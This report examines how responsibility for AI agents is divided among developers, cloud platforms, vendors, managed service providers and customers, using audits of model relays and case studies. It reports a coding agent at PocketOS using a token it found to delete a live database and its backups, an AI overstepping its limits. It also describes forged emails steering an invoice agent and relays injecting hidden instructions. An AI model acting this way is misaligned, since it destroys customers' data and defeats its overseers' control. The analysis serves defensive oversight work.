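A template does not by itself increase the average amount of harm. Suppose a technician has a 2% chance of making a serious mistake in any set-up. If the MSP sets up each of its 120 customers separately, it should expect 2.4 customers with a mistake, and there is a 91% chance of at least one. If it uses one template, there is a 2% chance that all 120 have the mistake and a 98% chance that none do, so the average is still 2.4. The template makes failures rarer but much larger. It also gives the MSP a reason to check more carefully, since testing one template for a day is far less work than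 testing each of 120 set-ups for a day.

The large failures are harder to recover from, though. If repairing one customer's systems takes a technician two days, repairing 120 customers' systems takes 240 days of work. That is six weeks for a team of eight, and the accounting firm might be last in the queue.

The same screen lets an MSP stop an agent faster, but only where the MSP still has the right access. An MSP with read-only access to a tenant can see the agent there but can't block it. Tight limits on the MSP's powers protect the customer from a careless or hacked MSP, but can also leave the MSP unable to help.

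Agent vendors' control can extend even further. In Microsoft's system, a vendor can publish a blueprint, a parent definition from which customers' tenants create their own copies of an agent. Datadog Security Labs points out that whoever controls the blueprint controls every agent identity made from it, including those in other companies' tenants. For the same reason, disabling a blueprint everywhere is a very effective emergency stop, but it can also cut off customers whose agents were working properly.

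### Two attacks and one agent's mistake

The best-known failure of this kind, which did not involve AI, was the 2021 attack on Kaseya VSA, a program that MSPs use to install software on their customers' computers. On July 2, the criminal group REvil exploited flaws in VSA servers that MSPs ran themselves, and used the servers to send ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, to the computers they managed. Dutch security researchers had reported flaws to Kaseya in April, and the company was still working on the last fixes. Kaseya said the attackers had directly compromised fewer than 60 of its customers and, through them, fewer than 1,500 other businesses. The Swedish grocery chain Coop closed most of its 800 or so shops because its tills stopped working. REvil demanded $70 million for a key to unlock all the files. Kaseya told its customers to switch off their VSA servers at once,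 and obtained a working key about three weeks later.

The Kaseya attack reached customers through their MSPs. Customers could have lost their files even if they had made no security mistakes, because their computers were set up to accept whatever Kaseya's VSA software sent.

The 2025 Salesloft theft was also an attack through an intermediary, this time through an AI product. Salesloft's Drift is a chat agent that talks to visitors on a company's website and can record what it learns in the company's Salesforce customer database. To do that, it holds a token, a digital key that lets software in without a password. According to Salesloft's account of the investigation, intruders had access to its code repositories between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and stole customers' tokens. Google's threat researchers found that the thieves used the tokens from August 8 to at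 least August 18 to copy data out of Salesforce, then searched that data for passwords and cloud keys. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on August 20.

The thieves had Drift's tokens and didn't need the agent, so the model's behavior played no part in the theft. An MSP could have chosen the best-behaved agent in Gray Swan's tests and still lost its customers' data this way. Removing the chat window from a customer's website wouldn't have stopped the thieves either. To suspend an agent properly, an MSP also has to cancel every token and key the agent holds.

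In April 2026 an agent itself caused the damage at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. PocketOS was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the Opus versions in Gray Swan's tests. During a routine task in a test environment, the agent ran into a credential that didn't match. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) reports that it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, and found a token for the job in an unrelated file. The agent had guessed that the volume was separate from the live system. According to IT Pro, the founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a single command deleted the live database and all the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

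The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) by IANS, a security research firm. PocketOS's customers lost reservations and customer records, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The account comes mainly from Crane, who had some reason to emphasise the agent's part. IANS puts much of the blame on people's design choices, including excessive access and weak backups. I think both accounts are right. Nobody attacked PocketOS or told the agent to look for a token, but a token with narrower powers or a backup kept elsewhere would have greatly reduced the damage.

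The public record to December 2026 seems to contain no well-documented case of an agent run by an MSP or integrator doing damage comparable to that at PocketOS, which is not an MSP. That is only weak reassurance, because few MSPs would want to publicise such a case. An MSP's own files may contain tokens for many customers, so an agent that searched them for a token could do more harm than the one at PocketOS.

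MSPs have begun to build agents for that kind of setting. By July 2026, the Canadian firm MIPGlobal had replaced one vendor's tools with agents it built itself, saving about $1,200 a month, according to *AI Coding Upends The MSP Software Model* (Fairfield, 2026).

### Do MSPs have the people for it?

The most direct evidence is a 2025 survey of 1,019 MSPs in the US, Canada and the UK by OpenText, a company that sells security software to them. *OpenText Survey Shows AI is Driving MSP Growth* (DeCarlo, 2025) reports that about 92% said interest in AI was helping them grow, but only half had the resources and expertise to help customers deploy it. Document Media reported that 90% had felt ready in 2024. The work probably got harder or MSPs learned how much of it there was, since they are unlikely to have lost that much skill in a year.

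Kaseya's *2026 State of the MSP report* (2026) found a similar gap between demand and supply. The company surveyed more than 1,000 MSPs worldwide, according to IT Pro's *AI demand soars as traditional deal sizes shrink, Kaseya reports*. Of those surveyed, 48% named AI and automation as a top customer need in 2026, 38% offered it as a service and 13% counted it among their main sources of revenue. The share reporting difficulty hiring skilled technicians rose from 9% to 16%. Kaseya sells automation to MSPs, so it benefits if they appear short of staff.

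Money may be a bigger obstacle than skill. In the same survey, 55% of MSPs said their typical customer spent less than $25,000 a year on managed services. That has to cover work ranging from laptop repairs to backups, which leaves little to pay someone to read an agent's logs. Business of Tech, a news service for MSPs, argues that existing contracts were priced for support and that MSPs should define and charge for agent oversight separately.

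These surveys measured how ready MSPs feel, without testing them. An MSP that has never had an agent go wrong may overestimate its readiness.

### Are customers asking for less supervision?

Customers eager to adopt AI may push MSPs to let agents act without approval. *9 MSP Execs On AI Usage Concerns In 2026* (Alspach, Fairfield and Kovar, 2026) quotes Martin Perkins, who founded an IT consultancy in Indiana, as saying about AI that there is "almost a panic to use it" among customers. *Survey* (Vizard, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of 600 decision-makers at organisations with 200 to 1,000 staff were considering a change of MSP within a year. Limited support for AI and automation was one of the two most common reasons, at 33%. Corsica Technologies, which paid for the survey, sells managed services and could gain business from customers who switch.

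Many companies want more AI but still want people to supervise it. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 90% of companies wanted to move towards autonomous IT within two years, but 77% said their organisation hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without a person's approval. Technical specialists favoured supervision more than their managers did.

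The pressure could still grow, because approvals take time. More than 80% of the leaders in Rubrik's survey said their agents took more work to oversee manually than they saved. A customer in that position has a reason to ask its MSP to raise the limit below which payments need no approval, even if it would never ask to remove the limit.

### With an MSP or alone

The case for using an MSP is that without one, the office manager at the accounting firm could buy an agent with a credit card, accept every permission it requested and never open the logs. Larger firms struggle too. In research by WatchGuard, which sells its products through MSPs, 54% said they couldn't monitor and respond to threats around the clock.

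The security company Cynet surveyed 1,600 people in nine countries and found that 60% of in-house teams had suffered a security incident in the past two years, compared with 22% of MSPs' clients, according to SC Media's *MSPs lead in AI security adoption over in-house teams, report finds* (2026). I wouldn't put much weight on the size of that gap, because Cynet sells to MSPs, companies with their own security teams tend to be larger and more attractive targets, and those teams may notice incidents that a small client never hears about. The survey also covers security incidents in general, so it doesn't show whether MSPs or in-house teams are better at stopping an agent from deleting the wrong files.

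Still, the argument holds up fairly well for a firm of 40 people. Suppose the firm would have a 10% chance each year of a serious loss from a badly configured agent if it managed the agent alone. Suppose also that an MSP would cut that chance to 2% but add a 1% chance of a failure that hits all its customers together. The firm's total risk would fall from 10% to about 3%. It would be better off alone only if the chance of a shared failure were above about 8%.

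These numbers are invented, and they depend on the MSP doing the work after installation. An MSP that installs the agent and then ignores it exposes the firm to the shared risk with much less of the protection. The firm can check this without technical knowledge by asking the MSP who reviewed the agent's actions last week and when it last practised switching the agent off.

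## How cloud security divides responsibility, and what changes with agents

An MSP is likely to review an agent's actions only if somebody has made that review its job. Cloud companies faced a similar problem when businesses first moved their computing out of their own buildings. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) recounts that nobody was sure whether the cloud company or its customer had to answer for a breach, and that the eventual answer was both. The industry set this out in the shared responsibility model, a published, layer-by-layer division of security tasks between the two. Several organisations have since adapted it to AI.

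### Where the line falls in the cloud

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS looks after the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that splits one machine among many customers, while the customer looks after its data, its accounts and whatever it runs in the cloud.

The customer's share of the security work depends on what it rents. Suppose an accounting firm keeps its clients' ledgers in the cloud. If it rents a bare virtual server (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS), it has to update the operating system, set up the firewall and secure the ledger program. If it rents a platform that runs its programs (platform as a service, or PaaS), the cloud company takes over the operating system. If it subscribes to finished ledger software (software as a service, or SaaS),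 it mainly has to decide who can log in and what data to store there. The customer always keeps some responsibility, because the cloud company can't know, for example, that an employee has left and should lose access.

In cloud security, whoever controls a layer is responsible for securing it, since a company can't update a machine it can't log in to. Microsoft takes a similar approach in its guidance on AI, where security generally falls to whoever performs the task. But the name of a task doesn't always make clear who is responsible for it. AWS patches its own machines, while customers patch the operating systems they install on them, so a contract that just says "patching" could leave either one undone.

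Audited standards require a responsibility matrix, a table that lists each requirement and names who meets it. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires a business that takes card payments to record which requirements it meets itself, which an outside firm meets for it and which they share. The outside firm must supply this information on request, and the business must check the firm's compliance at least once a year. If a shop hires a managed service provider (MSP) to run its firewall, the row for firewall rules would name the MSP, and the row for checking card terminals for tampering would name the shop. An assessor can then ask each for proof. FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, uses a similar table, in which the cloud company marks the controls it leaves wholly or partly to the agency buying the service.

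PCI DSS treats an MSP that manages a firewall as a "service provider", so the MSP appears in the table by name. The scheme is weaker for small businesses because many small merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire, and a mistake in their table could go unnoticed for years.

### The versions for AI

Microsoft divides an AI product into a platform layer that runs the model, an application layer that connects it to instructions, plugins and data, and a usage layer that covers the people who use it. A customer that brings its own model to rented servers has to secure the model, the data and the application. With a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft says the customer must still manage how staff use the service and secure the data they put in or get out. Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products because these require the least expertise, which is good advice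 for a firm of 40 people.

AWS had no AI-specific version of its shared responsibility model by late May 2026, according to the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which covers AWS's service for running agents, applies the general division between AWS and the customer unchanged. AWS also publishes two tables that sort AI systems into categories. They show a customer how strict the controls should be, but not which company should supply them. The *AI Security Scoping Matrix* has five categories, running from staff who use a public chatbot to an organisation that trains its own model. The *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* has four, based on how freely an agent acts. An agent that pays invoices would be in the second category if a person approved every payment and in the third if nobody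 did.

CoSAI's framework is the most detailed. It extends earlier three-layer models to five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform and model. Its central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI applies this to a chatbot that leaks personal data after someone slips it malicious instructions. The model developer is accountable for how susceptible the model is to such instructions, and the cloud platform for keeping customers' systems apart. The company that built the chatbot is accountable for its input checks and data access, and the organisation using it for classifying the data properly. After an incident, each of the four has a specific question to answer, which is better than all of them blaming one another.

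Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that use agents. It tells them to settle each party's obligations in contracts and to ask vendors for features such as limited access keys and logs of what the agent did. If a vendor can't supply these, IMDA suggests restricting the agent's access to sensitive data or looking for another product.

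All of these versions leave the customer in charge of its own staff, access rules and data, but they differ on who is accountable for what an agent does. IMDA says that organisations deploying agents remain accountable for the agents' decisions and actions. SoftwareOne (2026) describes Microsoft's approach to its Agent 365 product as one in which the customer "owns the outcomes" of what its agents do under human authority. CoSAI shifts accountability for an agent's behaviour to the company that built the application once the agent can carry out a plan that a person has approved. The vendor of the invoice agent would therefore be accountable for its behaviour under CoSAI's version, while the accounting firm would be accountable under the other two.

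None of these versions has a column for MSPs or resellers. CoSAI's tables have columns for the developer, the cloud platform, the agent platform, the application developer and the customer. IMDA's simplified supply chain diagram also omits resellers and MSPs. SoftwareOne resells Microsoft's software, yet its account of Agent 365 splits the work between the platform and the customer.

The omission matters less if the columns stand for roles that any company can fill. CoSAI counts a firm that adapts a model with its own instructions as an application developer, so an MSP that rewrites an agent's instructions might become one. CoSAI also has a governance role for whoever acquires and governs AI systems on an organisation's behalf, which describes much of an MSP's work. But an MSP has to decide for itself which roles it fills, and its customer may disagree.

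The word "customer" raises a similar problem. In AWS's division of responsibility, the customer is whoever holds the AWS account. For the invoice agent, that is the agent vendor, so the accounting firm isn't a party to the division.

### A matrix for the accounting firm

The table below divides eight tasks among the five parties in the invoice example. It applies when the MSP's contract covers general IT support and doesn't mention agents. "Unassigned" means the party is well placed to do the task, but nobody has taken it on. "Assumed" means two parties each expect the other to do the task.

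| Task | Developer | Cloud platform | Agent vendor | MSP | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Trains and tests the model | Serves the model | Chooses the model and tests the product | Unassigned: test the agent on this firm's invoices | No part |
| Filters | Trains the model to resist hostile text | Assumed: screen incoming text | Assumed: screen incoming text | No part | No part |
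| Tools | No part | No part | Builds the payment tool | Connects it to the bank | Says what it is for |
| Permissions | No part | No part | Requests access | Assumed: set a payment limit | Assumed: set a payment limit |
| Data | No part | Protects what it stores | Decides what the agent sends to the model | Opens the mailboxes | Unassigned: decide which mail the agent may read |
| Monitoring | Depends on what the platform shares | Watches its own service | Records the agent's actions | Assumed: review payments | Assumed: review payments |
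| Shut-off | Can cut off the vendor | Can close the vendor's account | Can disable the product everywhere | Can disable this firm's agent | Unassigned: decide when to stop it |
| Incident reports | Receives reports about the model | Handles incidents in its own service | Assumed: investigate and report | Assumed: investigate and report | Tells the MSP |

The published guidance could easily cause the confusion over filters. Microsoft builds a safety system into its hosted models but says the application needs its own, and a hurried vendor could assume the built-in one is enough. CoSAI makes the developer accountable for content filtering and gives day-to-day responsibility to the organisation using the product, which in this example would be an office manager who has no filter to adjust.

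The payment limit is the easiest gap to close, because one email would settle it. The MSP is waiting for the firm to say how much the agent may pay, while the firm assumes that the MSP, as its IT expert, has already chosen a sensible figure.

Four companies can shut off the agent, but none has agreed to decide when to do so. CoSAI's example table calls for a halt within ten seconds of a safety violation, on the authority of an "incident commander", a post few accounting firms have. If the agent began paying one forged £4,200 invoice an hour at 7pm on a Friday and nobody stopped it, it would have paid out £260,400 by 9am on Monday.

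Incidents are likely to go unreported because, from the cloud platform's side, nothing has gone wrong. Under AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS is responsible for incidents in the service itself and the account holder is responsible for the rest. If a model reads a forged email and returns a payment instruction, the service is still running normally. The vendor has the agent's records and the MSP has the firm's sign-in logs, so neither can reconstruct the incident alone.

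Eight of the 11 marked cells belong to the MSP or the customer. That partly reflects the assumption about the contract, and an MSP that sold agent supervision as a defined service could clear most of them. (How contracts pass such duties along comes later.)

### Does an agent come apart into layers?

Cloud layers are largely independent. AWS can fix a flaw in its server software without knowing whether a customer is running a ledger or a video game, and the fix protects both. An agent's behavior, however, depends on its model, instructions, tools and data together. Suppose the developer trained its model to follow instructions closely, the vendor told the agent to clear invoices promptly, the MSP connected a working payment tool, and the firm supplied a genuine mailbox. Each party's part could pass inspection, and the agent might still pay the forger.

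Reed and colleagues argue that, in AI supply chains in general, some risks come from the way different suppliers' parts interact, and appear only once the customer starts using the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts a vending machine experiment that illustrates this. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, which lost money. With improved models and a second agent as "CEO", the shop did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation 5. The setting had changed, including the people who were trying to persuade the system to do things.

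Even CoSAI's detailed scheme doesn't clearly assign responsibility for the forged email. For finished software, CoSAI makes the customer accountable for what users type in and the application developer accountable for documents the software retrieves. Nobody at the accounting firm typed the forged email. The agent retrieved it, which suggests the vendor is accountable, but the email came from the firm's own mailbox, where a stranger had sent it.

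The rule that one party is accountable also no longer applies when agents are highly autonomous. CoSAI grades autonomy from 0 to 5. At levels 4 and 5, where people handle only exceptions or review the work afterwards, the application developer shares accountability for the agent's behaviour with the company that supplies its platform. An MSP could therefore change who is accountable by changing a setting. If it switched off approvals to save its customer time, the invoice agent could move from level 2 to level 4, and the platform company would become jointly accountable even if it didn't know the accounting firm was using the agent.

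A company can still restrict what an agent does without predicting its behaviour. For example, payment software can hold money until a person approves the payment, and AWS recommends similar fixed controls over an agent's tools, operations and data. If the firm's bank releases no more than £5,000 a day to the agent, forged invoices can cost the firm at most £25,000 over a five-day working week, whichever model the agent uses. One company can be responsible for that limit and test it separately, as in the cloud.

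Restrictions of this kind limit the damage an agent can do but don't make it behave well within them. An agent restricted to known suppliers can still pay the same bill twice. Restrictions on data also have to apply before the data reaches the model because, as AWS points out, the model doesn't enforce access control on what it receives. Whoever connects the mailbox therefore has to keep confidential mail out beforehand. The shared responsibility model thus carries over fairly well to payment limits, access rights and logs. Testing the assembled agent has to be assigned separately, most naturally to the vendor, which can test a typical set-up, and the MSP, which can test the customer's actual one.

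### How often customers get their part wrong

Most of the evidence on misunderstanding comes from the cloud. In a survey of 750 IT and security professionals published in 2020 by Oracle and the accounting firm KPMG, only 8% of the security executives said they fully understood the shared responsibility model. Full understanding is a high bar, and the survey measured confidence rather than testing knowledge. Oracle also sells cloud services and security. Still, the respondents were specialists, and an office manager is unlikely to understand the model better than they do.

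Researchers can measure misconfiguration more directly. In 2013 the security company Rapid7 used the names of companies and websites to guess the names of AWS storage folders, known as buckets, then tried to open each one. It found 12,328 buckets, and about one in six (1,951) let anyone list their contents. Some owners will have intended this, for example to publish pictures on a website, so the rate of real mistakes was lower. The sample may also overrepresent less careful owners, because it included only buckets with guessable names.

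No comparable count seems to exist for agents. Microsoft's security researchers have published a list of ten common mistakes they saw in customers' systems, including agents that people can use without logging in, but the list doesn't include how many customers make each mistake. I expect mistakes to be more common with agents than with storage, because setting up a bucket involves one main question, who can read it, and setting up an agent involves at least the eight in the table.

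### Does the customer end up with too much?

Critics can fairly say that the model puts risk on those least able to bear it. The companies that wrote the AI versions were dividing duties between themselves and others. CoSAI's founding members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Cisco, another founder. CoSAI's advice on putting the framework into practice begins with 30 days of planning and 90 days of work, and includes a governance committee with a sponsor and five leads. If a different person filled each seat, six of the accounting firm's 40 staff would sit on the committee.

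The division of responsibility can also change without the customer's agreement. An analyst at Securosis accepts that customers are responsible for their settings, but complains that AWS introduced a data retention setting for some models on Bedrock without warning. A single command changes the setting for a whole account, so an agent vendor that ran it could affect every business that uses its product.

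Customers with technical expertise can also make security mistakes. In 2019 an intruder took data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One through a firewall that the bank, which had a large technology staff, had misconfigured on AWS. AWS said its infrastructure had worked as designed. Two US senators asked regulators to investigate whether Amazon should have offered a protection that its rivals already offered, and AWS added a stronger defence that November.

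The reply to the critics is that only the customer knows how it uses the system. The cloud platform can't tell a new supplier from a fraudster, or know that the accounting firm never pays anyone on a Sunday. If the vendor were responsible for every payment, it would probably either forbid most of them or charge for the risk.

I think the reply justifies giving the customer less responsibility than the current division does. Because the firm knows who its real suppliers are, it makes sense to have it supply a list of them, but not to make it configure the software that enforces the list. AWS made mistakes less likely without knowing what its customers kept in their storage buckets. Buckets had always started out private, but owners could open them by accident. Since April 2023, AWS has blocked public access to every new bucket unless the owner deliberately removes the block. An agent vendor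 could similarly ship its product with a block on paying any new supplier until a person approves that supplier.

The MSP can take on much of what remains, because it can learn a task once and do it for many customers. CoSAI recommends testing the off switch of the most autonomous agents every month or after each deployment. A 40-person firm would have to learn how to run that test for a single agent. An MSP that already knew how could run it for all 120 customers in 40 hours a month, at 20 minutes each.

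## Whether a developer's safeguards survive resale

The agent vendor, the MSP and the accounting firm can share the job of supervising the invoice agent, but all three also rely on protections that the developer built. How well a protection survives resale depends mostly on where it is implemented. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will usually refuse them no matter whose servers it runs on, but the developer can check only the customers it knows about.

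### Where the safeguards are

Some safeguards are in the model itself. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and to ignore hostile text in the documents it reads. The weights, the numbers that training produces, store this behaviour, so every copy of the model has it. An intermediary can still alter the behaviour by adding instructions or changing the model's settings.

Filters are separate programs that check the text going into and out of a model. They run on the servers that receive requests and return the model's answers, and they do not move with the model. If another company serves the model, either that company has to supply filters or the developer has to run its own on that company's servers.

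The agent's permissions are in the software around the model, so a payment limit set there stays in place when somebody changes the model or the host.

Whoever sells access to a model is the one who can verify a customer's identity, limit its use, look for signs of misuse and close its account. Each resale hides the next customer from the previous seller. If a relay serves 5,000 people through one account, the developer sees one customer with heavy use. It can cut off all 5,000, but it will struggle to identify the one who is writing malware.

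| Safeguard | Authorised cloud platform | Relay that passes requests to the real model | Open-weight model on a firm's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Travels with the model | Travels, but the relay can add instructions | Travels, unless someone retrains the model |
| Filters | The developer's, the platform's or both | Those of whoever serves the model | Only what the firm installs |
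| Agent permissions | Stay with the agent | Stay with the agent | Stay with the agent |
| Account checks | The platform's, sometimes the developer's too | Apply to the relay, not to its customers | None |

A relay can also swap the model for a cheaper one, in which case the customer loses the original model's trained behaviour too.

### What a cloud platform changes

Filters can work differently between sellers. Ansari compared them at four companies as they stood in May 2026. AWS sells a filter that customers pay for and configure. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers, and its staff can slow, suspend or end a customer's access. OpenAI offers a free service that checks only the text a customer's software sends to it. Google lets customers choose how strictly to block each of four categories of harm, but they can't adjust its additional filters for child sexual abuse material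 and personal data.

A rule that required only "output filtering" would therefore mean four different things. A vendor that built the invoice agent on Anthropic's service and later wrote a version for OpenAI's might also forget to connect the checking service, because the first version didn't need one.

Platforms also add their own checks. Google scans images that customers send to Anthropic's models for suspected child sexual abuse material, separately from Anthropic's own filtering. Ansari points out that a request to Claude on Google's platform therefore has to satisfy both companies' rules. This is mostly good for safety, since the developer can't switch off the platform's checks. But customers can't configure or appeal against them either, and an agent may complete a task on one platform but refuse it on another.

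Microsoft applies default filters to the models in its Foundry catalogue, except audio models, and customers can adjust the filters for each deployment. Only "managed" customers can apply for full control of the filters on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft says that nobody can currently become one. The default filters cover hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and attempts by users to override the model's instructions. A forged invoice contains nothing hateful or violent, and it comes from a stranger rather than a user, so the accounting firm shouldn't count on these filters to stop the payment.

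Buying through a cloud company doesn't always change who runs the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers pay through Microsoft's marketplace, but Anthropic operates the service, either on Microsoft's infrastructure or on its own. Even on Microsoft's infrastructure, Anthropic's safety systems flag content for Anthropic to review. But customers who buy this way lack some oversight tools, including Anthropic's Admin API and Compliance API. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) Anthropic recommends that these customers log their own activity for at least 30 days.

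### Who keeps the prompts, and for how long

Google Cloud says it logs every prompt and response for outside models that it designates as "Advanced AI", and that both it and the developer use automated tools to search the logs for abuse. These models include every version of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. For most of its own models, Google may log only prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious, for up to 90 days, and customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

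Ansari reports that Google keeps the logs for designated models for 60 days, which was correct when he collected his evidence but is now out of date. Google Cloud's terms, as updated on May 27, 2026, allowed up to 60 days. Its *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, as modified on July 30, allows up to 30, and Google's current documentation gives the same figure.

Here the developer's monitoring can survive the sale because the developer insists on it. Anthropic requires anyone who uses Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Google Cloud to share the logged data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. The accounting firm might not know about any of this. Somebody with administrator rights accepts the addendum once for each project, and for the invoice agent that person would work for the agent vendor. The vendor would be agreeing to let Google store the text of the firm's emails for up to 30 days, with human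 review where necessary. (The addendum also has terms for resellers, which come up with contracts.)

Account checks can reach a platform later than the models they apply to. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program that approves customers to use Claude for security work. In August 2026 Google Cloud listed the programme as unsupported, although it already sold the relevant models. By November, its customers could enrol. The delay probably did little harm, since customers without verification should get more restricted access.

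### When the firm deploying the model is dishonest

All of this assumes that the company serving the model follows its own rules. Ansari also considered firms that deploy a model in bad faith, for example by switching off filters or lying about which model they run. He rated 20 measures, including usage records, filters and off switches, against such firms at three levels of capability. Of the 60 ratings, 11 were adequate, 20 partial and 29 inadequate. Nine of the adequate ratings were at the lowest level, two were at the middle level and none were at the highest, where the adversary is a state.

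The decline occurs mainly because a more capable firm can run the model on its own machines, where a platform's filters, records and usage limits don't apply. The two measures that Ansari rates as adequate at the middle level both rely on cryptography. One signs the agent's tool calls so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. The other uses secure hardware to prove which model ran. None of the four companies offers this second measure for ordinary requests to a model, so he rated it on how he expects it to work once they do.

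The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater assessed how ready seven of the 20 measures are for use and agreed exactly with Ansari on five, but didn't assess how well the measures withstand a dishonest firm.

A typical MSP or reseller belongs at the lowest level, where Ansari rates all seven of his enforcement measures as adequate. That rating may be too generous, because it doesn't take many resources to lie about which model customers are getting. One person running a relay can send customers' requests to a cheap open-weight model and charge for an expensive one, and audits suggest that some relays do something like this.

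### What relays deliver

A customer can often tell a relay from an authorised platform before buying. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for services that sell access to models using their own credentials, don't disclose where they send requests, and get round developers' regional restrictions. These criteria exclude Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI's models and routing services that publish their routes. The study found 17 such relays, which had been used in 187 academic papers. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing.

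The researchers audited only three of the 17 relays in depth, choosing popular ones. Between September and December 2025 they requested eight models from each and compared the answers with those from official access. In 11 of the 24 combinations of relay and model (46%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Four of those 11 matched a larger or newer model. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its label but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through the relays, compared with 84% through Google. The researchers suspect that the relays had cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

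The effect on refusals is less clear. Zhang and colleagues sent disguised harmful requests, and a second model scored how harmful the answers were. When they wrote the requests backwards, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through official access and about 0.67 through the relays. The lower score may not reflect a stronger safeguard, because a model that reasons less may fail to decode the reversed text. In another test, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through one relay and 0.02 through official access, which is double but still tiny. The audit shows that a customer can't assume the developer's safety results apply to what a relay delivers, but it doesn't show that relays generally weaken refusals.

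Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, at 20 relays that sold one or both. For each model, they picked 25 questions that the official version answers reliably and cheaper models tend to miss. They asked each question five times and compared the relay's score with the official one. Answers differed measurably at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. In the worst case, a relay's Claude got 41% of the answers right, compared with 100% for the official version.

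The evidence for a link with price is suggestive but weak, because the sample wasn't random and a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if price made no difference. Zhang and colleagues found no link between a relay's prices and its loss of accuracy. Paying full price therefore gives a customer little assurance.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Seven switched between passing and failing, but six relays failed on at least one model both times. Some changes were probably statistical noise around the threshold, but others were large. At one relay that charged the official price, Astra went from slightly better than the official version to 25 percentage points worse. An agent vendor that tests a relay once therefore can't rely on the result two weeks later.

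The same study also checked permissions by sending Claude requests that included a tool and an explicit instruction not to use it. Four relays still returned a total of 30 calls to the tool, 24 of them from one relay. The official services returned none, and neither did the relays in the second round. The researchers' software didn't carry out the calls, but an invoice agent with a working payment tool might have. Wu and colleagues recommend that the customer's software reject any call that breaks the software's own rules, which would protect the accounting firm whether the relay or the model was at fault.

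Some relays may add text to requests, judging by their billing records. Developers bill by the token, which here means a fragment of a word. For one question that the official service counted as 36 tokens, three relays reported more than 4,400. The extra tokens, equal to about 3,000 words, could be hidden instructions that the relay adds to every request, or the count could be false. The researchers could check the account balance at one of the three relays, and it had charged for the extra tokens.

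Hidden instructions matter for safety because they can change how an unmodified model behaves. In an early trial, Wu and colleagues removed one instruction about refusals from their own prompt, and Claude's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40. The cause of the increase is uncertain, but the result suggests that added text alone could produce some of the gaps in the main test.

The most reassuring result is that the researchers found no planted commands, packages or links in 3,332 answers to harmless coding and set-up requests. They point out that earlier research did find malicious edits by relays, in agents that used tools and passwords. A relay operator who wanted to steal something would have had little reason to tamper with the requests in this study.

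These failure rates shouldn't be applied to the AWS, Google or Microsoft cloud platforms, which neither audit tested. Both audits used the developers' official services as the baseline. Substitution is probably far rarer on an authorised platform, because it has a contract with the developer and much more to lose from a swap, but this is inferred from incentives and hasn't been measured by either audit.

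### How an auditor detects a swapped model

Language models tend to give some answers more often than others to questions with no right answer, such as a request for a random number, and the most common answers differ between models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned this into a cheap test. The auditor asks the official service five such questions 1,000 times each and stores the answers for comparison, then asks the relay each question 50 times.

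For each question, the auditor compares the two sets of answers with a chi-squared test. The auditor calculates how often each answer would be expected if both sets came from the same model, then adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all the answers in both sets. Suppose the official model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies and the relay picks it in 20 of 50. If the models were the same, the expected count for the relay would be about 29.5. With all other numbers grouped as one answer, the total is about 7.9. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the models were the same, is about 0.005.

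The auditor then combines the five p-values in a way that gives most weight to the smallest:

T = (1/5) × Σ tan[π(½ − p)]

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while 0.005 adds about 64. If the other four questions each gave 0.5, T would be about 12.7 and the overall p-value about 0.025. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the auditor would flag the relay because of a single question. This is useful because two models may share most of their favourites, and a simple average would hide the one difference.

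Miao and colleagues tried all 240 possible swaps among 16 models. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost less than five cents. However, that accuracy figure averages 15 swaps with one honest case, so false alarms hardly affect it. At a threshold of 0.05, about one honest relay in 20 will fail. If 20 of 100 relays swapped models and the auditor caught them all, the auditor would also flag about four of the 80 honest ones, so about one accusation in six would be wrong.

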